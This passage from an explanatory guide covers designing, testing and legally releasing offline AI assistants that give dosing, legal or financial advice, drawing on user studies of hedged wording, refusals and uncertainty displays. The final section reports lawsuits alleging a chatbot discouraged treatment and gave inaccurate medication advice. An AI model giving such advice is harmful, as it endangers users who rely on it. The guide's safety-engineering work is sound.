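Newer models may well do better, but a high exam score won't show whether they do. Bean and colleagues compared participants' results with the models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions and found almost no relationship. They also used GPT-4o to simulate the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

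Asking users for missing facts, as the earlier sections recommend, may make them check the app's answer less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people on everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a lock. In one group, the assistant first asked two questions about the user's preferences. Each participant then received three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

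| Measure | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

After answering questions, participants felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They were most likely to miss a fault in the part of the reply that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of replies with such faults, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. A parent who has just typed in a child's weight may therefore assume that the dose is right for that weight.

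A vague suspicion did little to stop people accepting a faulty paragraph. At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who had noticed the exact fault accepted the paragraph in 24% of cases, compared with 90% for those who only suspected something was wrong and 92% for those who noticed nothing. Participants may have misremembered what they noticed once they knew the answer, but the gap is very large.

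### Doubt in words

An assistant's expression of doubt can affect trust (the user's opinion of the assistant), agreement (whether the user adopts its answer) and correctness (whether the user's final decision is right). Researchers measure these separately because they don't always change together. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the questions raised agreement while trust stayed about the same. A warning could also make people reject right and wrong answers equally often, which would lower agreement without improving their decisions.

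The most encouraging result comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine that used a language model. Answers with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", lowered people's confidence in the system and their agreement with it, but made their final answers more accurate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

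Users don't read every hedge as doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
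| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "most likely" as much as on "I am sure", although a developer might choose "most likely" for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The gap between "not sure" and the other phrases is much too large to be chance. An app could therefore use words to separate doubtful answers from confident ones, but not to distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a 70% chance.

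How much people rely on an answer because of its wording also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw the beginnings of a model's answers to hard geography questions in both languages, and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge out of habit and listeners allow for it.

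Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying two rates:

risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, this gives 0.38 × 0.66 = 25% in English and 0.70 × 0.79 = 55% in Japanese. The formula assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is plausible for geography questions they can't answer themselves. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which the models tested gave less often in Japanese, so the difference in the total number of errors people follow may be smaller.

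Rathi and colleagues point out that people tend to rely on answers that express no level of confidence even more than on strongly worded ones. If an app leaves out expressions of doubt to keep a reply short, many users will take the answer as certain.

### Doubt in numbers and colours

A percentage can make users overconfident, though it looks more precise than a phrase. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate their chance of being right. Some participants then saw a hosted model's answer, others also saw its confidence, and all could revise their replies.

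Seeing the model's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, and also seeing its confidence did not raise it significantly further. Participants initially overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. This overestimate grew by 4.2 points when they saw the answer alone and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% made participants surer of themselves but no more accurate.

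The models in this experiment were highly overconfident, so the result mainly shows the effect of inflated confidence percentages. Sun and colleagues did not test whether a calibrated 60% would have made people more careful. Developers still shouldn't display the raw percentage a small model states, because it is nearly always close to 100%.

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing a model's doubt about its answers. They gave 192 university graduates who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, along with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers with no indication of doubt. Each of the other three groups saw one type of display, which was either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of. Participants could open links or search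 the web before choosing between two possible answers.

| Doubt shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved people's decisions. Shading increased overall agreement with the model, although it was meant to draw attention to weak points. The diagram seems to have replaced other checks. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of the questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who were not shown the model's doubt. The single score and the diagram also made people less confident in their own answers.

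As in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the scores came from a model that was often confident when it was wrong, so we can't tell whether the problem was the display or the scores. The experiment does show that giving people more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them check more. There were only two possible answers, so guessing alone would produce agreement half the time. The 52% therefore doesn't mean that the model led half of the participants to believe a wrong answer.

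### General warnings

Most chatbots display a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues compared this kind of disclaimer with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the disclaimer. The others first read cards about particular risks, each with an example conversation and an explanation of why the reply might be inappropriate. All participants then read the same five prepared conversations about health.

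The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how language models produce such errors had no clear additional effect. Participants who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot than those who saw only the disclaimer (3.85 compared with 3.97). The warnings raised confidence among people who knew more about AI and lowered it among people who disliked analytical thinking.

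The warnings also shifted people's preference from chatbots towards web searches for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but participants still preferred a chatbot for companionship.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Their experiment also had no group without a disclaimer, so it can't show whether the short version has any effect. A simpler reason not to depend on the disclaimer is that it appears under right and wrong doses alike, so it can't help a parent tell them apart.

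### When the assistant declines

People may prefer a wrong answer to no answer, even when they doubt it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people saw prepared answers, some right and some wrong, to 18 general questions, including some about health, law and finance. In four of the five groups, the assistant declined to answer either two or four questions. Two of these four groups received a reason, either that the assistant had too little relevant information or that the information was conflicting.

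Participants rated wrong answers as less accurate than right ones but were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. The table gives their average satisfaction with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Questions declined | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller gain in the bottom row, where the refusal rate was 22%, could be chance. The assistant in the earlier example declines even more often, 30 questions out of 100, so it would probably need to offer more than a reason.

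Participants judged the answers of an assistant that sometimes declined to be about as accurate as those of one that never did. A developer therefore can't expect users to infer from an assistant's refusals that its other answers are more reliable.

The refusals in this experiment offered no next step, so they were abstentions rather than deferrals. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reacted better to refusals that gave information or directed them elsewhere. The participants also had no personal need for the answers. But the result is a warning to any developer who judges an assistant by user ratings, because users may rate a guess higher than an honest refusal.

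Ratings don't show what people do after a refusal, and Nahar and colleagues did not record whether participants would have rephrased the question, searched elsewhere, asked a professional or given up. The best comparison is the NHS 111 telephone service described earlier, where callers followed the advice about half the time. Those callers had spoken to a person, so people may follow an app's advice less often. The app should at least apply the same threshold to a reworded question, and keep the child's weight and the name of the medicine on the screen so the parent can read them to a pharmacist.

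Another option is to show the withheld answer as a guess. This helps only if users can tell good guesses from bad ones. Let r be the share of users who follow a right guess and w the share who follow a wrong one, and suppose everyone else goes to a pharmacist, at no loss. Then, with p, b and h as in the threshold formula:

value of showing the guess = p × r × b − (1 − p) × w × h

The value is positive only if:

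r / w > ((1 − p) × h) / (p × b)

For the parent near a pharmacy, with p = 0.7, b = 1 and h = 9, users would have to follow right guesses at least 3.9 times as often as wrong ones. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a single score agreed with 77% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.4. Having only two answers to choose from keeps that ratio low, but it is so far below 3.9 that the app shouldn't show this parent the guess.

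Professionals may be able to use a doubtful answer. When the physicians in the CORA experiment saw no support in the sources, they adopted 34% of the right answers that differed from their own and 8% of the wrong ones. The 8% is only 2 of 25 decisions, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that an assistant for nurses could show a doubtful answer that an assistant for parents should withhold.

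### Rules for wording a reply

None of these experiments tested a whole reply from a small offline model, so the following rules are starting points.

1. Put the doubt before the figure. Kim and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", which come first. A parent who sees "10 ml" first may stop reading there.

2. Use first-person doubt in one or two fixed phrases. Code should choose the phrase from the calibrated confidence. "Most likely" and "fairly sure" are unsuitable for doubtful answers because people rely on them too much.

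3. Keep percentages and shading off the screen. The evidence against them comes from overconfident hosted models, so a developer with well-calibrated confidence could test a number. Until then, the number is more useful inside the gate.

4. Name the uncertain fact and explain how to check it. "Check that the label shows this strength" gives the parent something to do, while "this may be wrong" produces only the vague suspicion that changed almost nothing in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

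5. Repeat the facts that the user supplied. People check less after answering questions, so the app should put the weight and the strength next to the dose. Zheng and colleagues did not test this remedy.

6. Give one main action and say when to take it. The participants in the study by Bean and colleagues chose badly among several possible conditions. A tenant is likewise better served by "call a housing adviser tomorrow morning" than by a list of five organisations.

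7. Show a source only if somebody has checked that it supports that exact claim. A source that merely concerns the same medicine or law can make a wrong answer more convincing.

8. When the assistant declines, give the reason and the next step together. The reason should be specific, such as a missing strength or a rule that may have changed. The pension saver, for instance, should learn which figure the assistant couldn't confirm and ask the scheme for it.

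9. Test the wording separately in each language. A literal translation of "I'm not sure" may cause less caution, as it seems to in Japanese.

10. Put general warnings on the first screen and don't count them as protection. A warning about health advice may correct too much trust before the first question, but each reply still needs its own doubt.

### The child's dose in two versions

In the earlier example, the app calculates a dose of 10 millilitres for a child of 16 kilograms and a liquid with 24 milligrams per millilitre (again, only to illustrate). A poor reply would be:

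> "Your child most likely needs 10 ml. AI can make mistakes. Please consult a healthcare professional."

"Most likely" will sound almost certain to many parents. The reply doesn't mention the strength, so a parent who misread the label has no reason to look again. The advice to consult a professional doesn't specify who, when or why, and it would be the same if the child were seriously ill. A better reply would be:

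> "I'm not sure this dose is right for your bottle, because I can't see the label. Check that it shows 24 milligrams per millilitre. At that strength, the dose for a 16-kilogram child is 10 millilitres. If the label shows another strength or a different dose, don't give this amount. Read the label to a pharmacist over the phone. Leave at least the time stated on the label between doses. Call an ambulance if your child is hard to wake or struggles to breathe."

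This version is much longer, and a tired parent may skip part of it. The app could put the check on a separate screen and show the dose only after the parent has entered the strength a second time. That takes a few more seconds, but it doesn't depend on the parent reading every sentence. The assistant expresses doubt about the bottle but not about the arithmetic, which the app does in code. If it expressed doubt about everything, parents would soon learn to ignore its doubts.

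If the strength on the label is unreadable, the assistant should decline. A bare "I am unable to answer that question", the wording that Nahar and colleagues used, would leave the parent with nothing to do. A useful deferral gives the reason and the next step:

> "I can't give you a dose, because I don't know how strong this medicine is, and if I guess wrong, the dose could be far too high. Don't give any from this bottle. Call a pharmacist now and tell them your child weighs 16 kilograms. If you can't reach one, call a medical advice line. Call an ambulance if your child is hard to wake or struggles to breathe."

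The deferral doesn't mention 10 millilitres, even as a guess. A parent who can't reach anyone would be tempted to use that figure, and with the stronger liquid it would be about twice the intended dose.

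## How to test and release an assistant that nobody monitors

The maker of an offline assistant can't monitor it after release, so they have to find its faults beforehand. Testing can do part of what monitoring does, but it is a poor way to find rare, severe errors.

### A test protocol

The team should test exactly what people will install: the quantized weights, prompt, settings, gate, calibration curve, thresholds, dated tables and list of danger signs.

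1. Before anyone sees an answer, professionals in each field define a severe error. In medicine it might be advice that could kill or cause lasting injury. In law and finance it might be advice that could cost someone a home, a legal claim or a large sum they can't recover. A missing warning can also be a severe error. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, cite an evaluation of clinical summaries in which 1.47% of the outputs contained invented statements and 3.45% left out something clinically significant.

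2. The team writes down the results it will accept for each field, language and user group.

3. Testers collect new questions of every kind in the table below. None of them may come from the sets used to fit the curve or choose the thresholds.

4. They run each question on the cheapest phone that the app supports, starting at the first screen and answering the app's own questions as a user would.

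5. Reviewers mark everything the user would see, including the referral. Two of them independently mark any answer that could be a severe error.

6. Testers also cause faults on purpose. They fill the phone's memory, set its clock back a year and interrupt the app halfway through an answer. If the confidence score is missing for any reason, the app must withhold the answer.

7. People from outside the team use the assistant.

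8. The team compares the results with the limits from step 2. If it changes anything to pass, it repeats the test with new questions.

| Kind of question | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A dose, with the weight, the strength and a medicine in the app's table | Give the right dose |
| Incomplete | "How much can a four-year-old have?" | Ask for the weight and the strength |
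| Unanswerable | A dose from a bottle with an unreadable label | Decline, give the reason and refer |
| False premise | How to invest an allowance larger than the legal limit | Correct the limit first |
| Out of date | A tax limit for a year after the table ends | Withhold the figure and name the official source |
| Emergency | A dose for a child who is hard to wake | Show the emergency instructions first |
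| Alarming but harmless | "Did I just give too much?", when the dose was normal | Check for danger, then answer without refusing |

The team should calculate coverage and false abstentions from the complete questions only, and report a separate pass rate for each of the other kinds. Otherwise, an assistant that declines everything could score well on a test with many unanswerable questions.

Testers should also break down results by user group. Liu and Liu cite a 2025 review in which 22 of 24 studies of language models in health found demographic bias. They recommend testing with matched cases that differ only in a detail such as ethnicity, gender, language or income. The model's advice should stay the same unless that detail matters medically. For an assistant that defers, testers should compare abstentions as well as answers. For example, it might give the correct dose to a parent who writes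 fluently but withhold it from one who asks the same question with spelling mistakes.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose a developer has to choose between two packages and tests each with the same 1,000 complete questions.

| Result | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the right answer | 820 | 780 |
| Answers shown | 900 | 700 |
| Wrong answers shown | 140 | 50 |
| Severe errors among them | 9 | 1 |
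| Right answers withheld | 60 | 130 |
| Selective risk | 15.6% | 7.1% |

Package A is four points more accurate. To compare the two for a parent near a pharmacy, let a right answer be worth 1 and an ordinary wrong one cost 9, as before, and let a severe error cost 200, like the tenfold overdose in the earlier example:

A: 760 × 1 − 131 × 9 − 9 × 200 = −2,219

B: 650 × 1 − 49 × 9 − 1 × 200 = 9

Package B is also better for a parent without help, who loses 4 whenever the assistant declines (−1,191 against −2,619 for Package A). If severe errors were penalized no more than other errors, Package A would be slightly better for that parent (−900 against −1,000 for Package B). The choice of package can therefore depend on nine severe errors in a thousand answers, which an accuracy score counts the same as any other mistakes.

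Selective risk has the same flaw, so anyone who publishes a package should report all the rows of this table.

### Testing with people

Testers write questions that include facts real users often leave out, as the experiments described earlier found. The team should therefore give participants a situation, such as a bottle, a thermometer and a description of a feverish child, and let them type what they like. It should then record what each participant would do next and whether that would be safe.

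Liu and Liu recommend testing consent screens with people who have limited health literacy, a disability, little experience with digital devices or emotional distress, and measuring whether they understand the choices or give up. The same people should test the advice. For a deferring assistant, the useful measures are how many participants follow a referral, how many reword the question until they get an answer, and how many tap "none" on the danger list even though the description includes a danger sign.

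A user test with 100 people can reveal a screen that misleads one person in ten, but it is much too small to find an error that occurs once in a thousand answers.

### How many questions it takes to find a rare error

If an assistant makes a severe error in a share p of cases, the chance that a test of n independent cases contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper bound introduced earlier, at 95% confidence:

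(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 300 cases finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. If the test finds any, it needs more cases to support the same limit.

| Severe errors found | Cases for a bound of 1% | Cases for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
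| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A test of 300 cases with no failures is weak evidence. An assistant that fails 0.1% of cases would pass 74% of the time, and one that fails 0.5% would pass 22% of the time.

Even a severe error rate of 0.1% causes a lot of harm when many people use the assistant. If 10,000 people each ask two questions a week, they ask about a million a year. About 1,000 of the answers will contain severe errors, and the developer will have no logs of them.

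Testers have to report whether the cases are questions asked or answers shown. A cautious assistant makes fewer severe errors per question simply because it answers fewer of them. If it answers 70% of questions, testers need about 4,300 questions to get 3,000 shown answers.

At five minutes per answer, one reviewer needs 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work, to check 3,000 answers. An assistant that covers medicine, law and finance in two languages has six combinations of field and language, and a separate bound of 0.1% for each would take 18,000 answers. Few small developers can pay for that much review, so they should start with one field in one language.

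A test can be much smaller if it concentrates on dangerous questions. Suppose 5% of questions are about doses and only those can lead to a severe error. If 150 dose questions produce no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 2% for dose questions and 5% of that, or 0.1%, for all questions. Sampling from all questions would take a test 20 times larger to reach the same overall bound, but the smaller test assumes that the other 95% of questions are harmless. The overall figure also understates the possible risk to parents who ask about doses, which could still be 2%.

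The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble real questions and that reviewers notice every severe error. Running 300 questions ten times each doesn't make 3,000 independent cases, because an error in the weights will recur in every run. Ten versions of a question about the same medicine aren't independent either. If reviewers overlook a third of the severe errors, a test of 3,000 cases in which they find none gives an upper bound of 0.15% instead of 0.1%.

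A supervised pilot is the best source of realistic cases. Several hundred volunteers use the finished package for a few weeks and agree to share every conversation, which professionals review each day. The developer will have no such logs after release. But volunteers know that somebody is reading, so they may leave out questions they would ask only in private, such as the tenant's question about unpaid rent. Clinicians also need a way to reach a volunteer who has just received dangerous advice.

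### What can replace monitoring

Liu and Liu describe how a provider should respond to a critical failure in a mental health chatbot with more than a million monthly users. The provider should suspend the affected feature within 24 hours where technically possible, notify the regulator within 72 hours where the law requires it, and have an independent board investigate the cause. They wrote this for hosted products and present much of it as untested proposals. An offline developer could notify a regulator just as quickly, but can't suspend a feature on a phone that never connects. The following measures partly substitute for suspension.

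An expiry date makes the app stop giving some or all answers after a set day. This limits how long an unnoticed mistake can recur and forces the developer to test again. It doesn't correct the mistake, though, and a new version with the same mistake can repeat it until the next expiry date. The app also relies on the phone's clock being right. A nurse in a clinic without a network may lose the assistant on the day it expires, so only figures and advice that can become dangerous should stop completely. Danger signs and emergency instructions should remain available.

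Signed updates let the developer correct mistakes without letting attackers install altered files. The developer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the new file, and the app checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a single byte, the check fails. The app should also reject correctly signed files that are older than the installed version, or an attacker could bring back a known fault. A valid signature shows who released the file, but not whether its advice is good. Updates also reach only people who connect to the internet and install them, which may exclude the users who most need an offline assistant.

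If something goes wrong, a log on the phone can show what happened. Xie, Liu and Liu, in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, suggest that hospitals check whether a later reviewer has the model, platform, time and data sources behind an AI's advice. An offline app can record these along with the question, the facts the user entered, the model's confidence, the deferral threshold and the reply. A doctor who treats a child the next day can then see which dose the app gave. But anyone with access to the phone can read the log too, and a tenant who shares a phone with a relative may not want them to find a question about eviction. The app should therefore encrypt the log and let the user delete single entries or turn logging off. Developers can learn from a log only if somebody shares it with them.

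Voluntary reports can alert the developer to some mistakes but will miss most of them. Suppose users recognise one in twenty of the 1,000 severe errors and report one in ten of those. The developer receives five reports, and if they describe five different mistakes, each looks like an isolated case. The developer also can't estimate the error rate from the number of reports, because nobody knows how many questions people asked. A pharmacist or housing adviser is more likely to notice a wrong answer than the user, so the app should let professionals report too. It can attach the relevant log entry to the report, after showing the user exactly what it will send.

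Aggregate statistics can reveal changes in use without revealing what any one person did. In a method called randomized response, each phone answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant declined its latest question. The app picks a random bit. Half the time it sends the true reply, and half the time it sends "yes" or "no" at random. If 40% of the replies are "yes", the developer can work out the true share:

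true share = 2 × (reported share − 0.25) = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 30%

A phone that declined is only three times as likely to reply "yes" as one that didn't, so a single reply proves little about its owner. Repeated replies about the same thing would reveal more. This is a simple form of differential privacy, which Liu and Liu recommend for health data. With 10,000 phones, the estimate usually falls within 2 percentage points of the truth, so the developer could see that the assistant now declines 40% of questions instead of 30%, perhaps because people ask about a new medicine.

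A phone can't count severe errors because it can't tell which answers were wrong. Even if it could, noise of 2 percentage points would hide a rate of 0.1%. Sending any statistics also requires a connection and weakens the promise that nothing leaves the phone, so the app should ask users first. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

A university or consumer group can test exactly what people have installed, because an offline package is a fixed file, whereas a hosted model can change between two tests. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a Northwestern Medicine study in which none of ten apps that analyse photos for skin cancer met benchmarks for identifying concerning lesions. A developer can make outside tests easier by publishing its test questions, the results and the exact version number. It should keep some questions secret, or the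 next model may learn them in training.

All these measures depend on the app, and users can alter or remove safeguards in weights they hold.

### Licences and platform rules

A model licence is a contract between the publisher of the weights and whoever uses them. It can forbid certain uses, as Google's terms for its medical models do, and it can also try to exclude the publisher's liability.

When an app uses a phone's built-in model, the phone maker chooses the weights and can replace them in a system update, after which the app's curve and thresholds no longer fit. The app should check the model's version each time it starts and withhold risky answers until the developer has tested the new one. The phone maker's terms may also restrict medical, legal or financial uses, so the developer has to read them before building the app. An app store can refuse or remove an app that breaks its rules,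 but copies already on phones usually stay there. Liu and Liu suggest that app stores could require safety certification for health assistants, but say the idea still needs validation.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for damage from a defect, even if the maker was not at fault. This applies whether the software runs on a server or on the user's device, and whether or not the user paid, as long as the maker supplies it commercially. The rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Each EU country has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. Five days before that deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*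 (Januschewsky, 2026).

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. So it could help the parent whose child received an overdose, but probably not the tenant who misses a deadline or the worker who loses pension income. The tenant and the worker would have to rely on national contract or negligence law.

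| Situation | Who could be liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| A company's free app gives a dangerous dose | The company |
| A volunteer publishes weights free of charge, outside any business, and a parent runs them directly | Nobody |
| A company builds those weights into its app | The company, but not the volunteer |
| A company substantially changes another maker's product without that maker's consent and sells it | The company that changed it |
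| An app gives a wrong deadline or pension rule, and the only loss is money | Nobody |

The second and third rows follow from an exception for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in an open repository doesn't count as placing it on the market. Supplying it for a price does, as does supplying it in return for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve security or compatibility.

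Many models with downloadable weights may not qualify. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024) lists the liability directive's definition, which requires that users be free to use, modify and redistribute the software. A licence that forbids diagnosis without official approval restricts use, so a model released under one probably falls outside the definition. The directive also refers to openly shared source code, so it is unclear whether sharing only the weights is enough. A large company that gives weights away to attract customers may also be acting commercially, even though nobody pays for them.

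It is also unclear whether wrong advice counts as a product defect. The recitals of the European Union directive say that information is not a product, so the directive would not make anyone liable for a wrong dose in an e-book. An app that calculates a wrong dose because it multiplies the child's weight by the wrong number is faulty software. A model that writes a wrong dose from memory is somewhere between the two. The recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers and refer to damage that software causes "through its execution", which favours the parent's claim, but courts will have to decide.

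A warning on the first screen will not protect the developer. Under the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, and reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by lack of concentration. A developer can easily foresee that a tired parent might misread a label. The developer also cannot avoid liability by having users accept all risks in the terms of use, because the directive doesn't let a contract limit liability. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

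The parent normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer fails to do so. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. A dated test protocol with its results therefore gives the developer evidence to disclose and to use in its defence. The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. It is unlikely to cover a mistake that a few hundred questions about doses would have revealed.

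Under the rules on updates, an offline app stays within its developer's control for as long as the developer can update it, and during that time the developer is liable for failing to supply an update that safety requires. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the strength of a children's medicine a year after the app's release. If the developer can update the app but leaves the old strength in its table, the developer may be liable for a resulting overdose. A developer who can't send updates has a better defence, because the fault arose after the app's release.

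A developer still has reason to correct a package after releasing it. Giving up control doesn't excuse a fault that was there from the beginning, and nearly all of the model's own mistakes are of that kind. Correcting them early protects both the child and the developer.

If the app uses the phone's built-in model, the app developer and the phone maker may each be liable for the full damage. The phone maker can defend itself by proving that the app's design, such as its prompt, caused the fault. If a maker is outside the EU, its importer or EU representative may also have to pay.

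The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members opposed more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### US rules on medical software and professional advice

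The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document without binding force, explains when software that supports medical decisions is not a device. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
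3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of mainly relying on the software.

An assistant for nurses could meet all four conditions if it shows the guideline behind each answer. An assistant for parents can't meet the last two, because a parent is not a health professional. It may still not need approval if it falls outside the definition of a device for another reason, or if it belongs to a group of low-risk software for which the FDA currently doesn't enforce the requirements. But software that gives a dose for a particular sick child is much less likely to belong to that group than software that explains what a fever is. An app that judges a photo of a rash fails the first condition whoever uses it.

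A developer's label for an assistant shouldn't decide whether it gets reviewed. Liu and Liu point out that developers can avoid review by marketing an assistant that gives medication advice as a wellness product. They propose classifying assistants by capability instead. The developer of an offline assistant can do this without waiting for a law, by treating every question the assistant will answer as part of its purpose.

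The rules for generative AI medical devices are not yet settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers testing these devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The paper ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). An offline assistant that gives a parent a dose, with no clinician to check it, would probably rank high on both, and its maker would struggle to meet a requirement to monitor it after sale. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the agency to hold developers responsible for how these devices perform, because developers are best placed to evaluate them.

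US states also allow only licensed people to practise medicine or law. General information is usually allowed, but advice on one person's case may not be, and the boundary differs between states. The tenant's assistant carries less legal risk when it explains how an eviction works than when it says a particular notice is invalid. Because the boundary is uncertain for software, the developer needs a lawyer's opinion for each state where the app gives personal advice. According to Tanatarova, a draft bill in Utah would establish when AI developers, doctors and health care organisations are liable for harm to patients.

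### Lawsuits over chatbot advice

Two pending lawsuits, both described by Tanatarova, concern medical advice from ChatGPT. In July 2026 a man in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lung nearly killed him. In October the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after reducing her medication, sued the company and its chief executive over what they call dangerous and inaccurate advice. These are allegations, and developers cannot yet tell from either case what a court will require.

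Both also concern a hosted service, where the provider may have a record of the conversation and could have changed the model at any time. The developer of an offline assistant has no such record. If the parent sues over a wrong dose, the court may have the developer's test results and a copy of the package, but the model's output is partly random, so running the same question again may not reproduce the answer. The log on the parent's phone could be the only evidence of what the assistant wrote. The log can also count against the parent, for example by showing that they entered the wrong strength, and under the European Union directive the developer can ask the court to order its disclosure.
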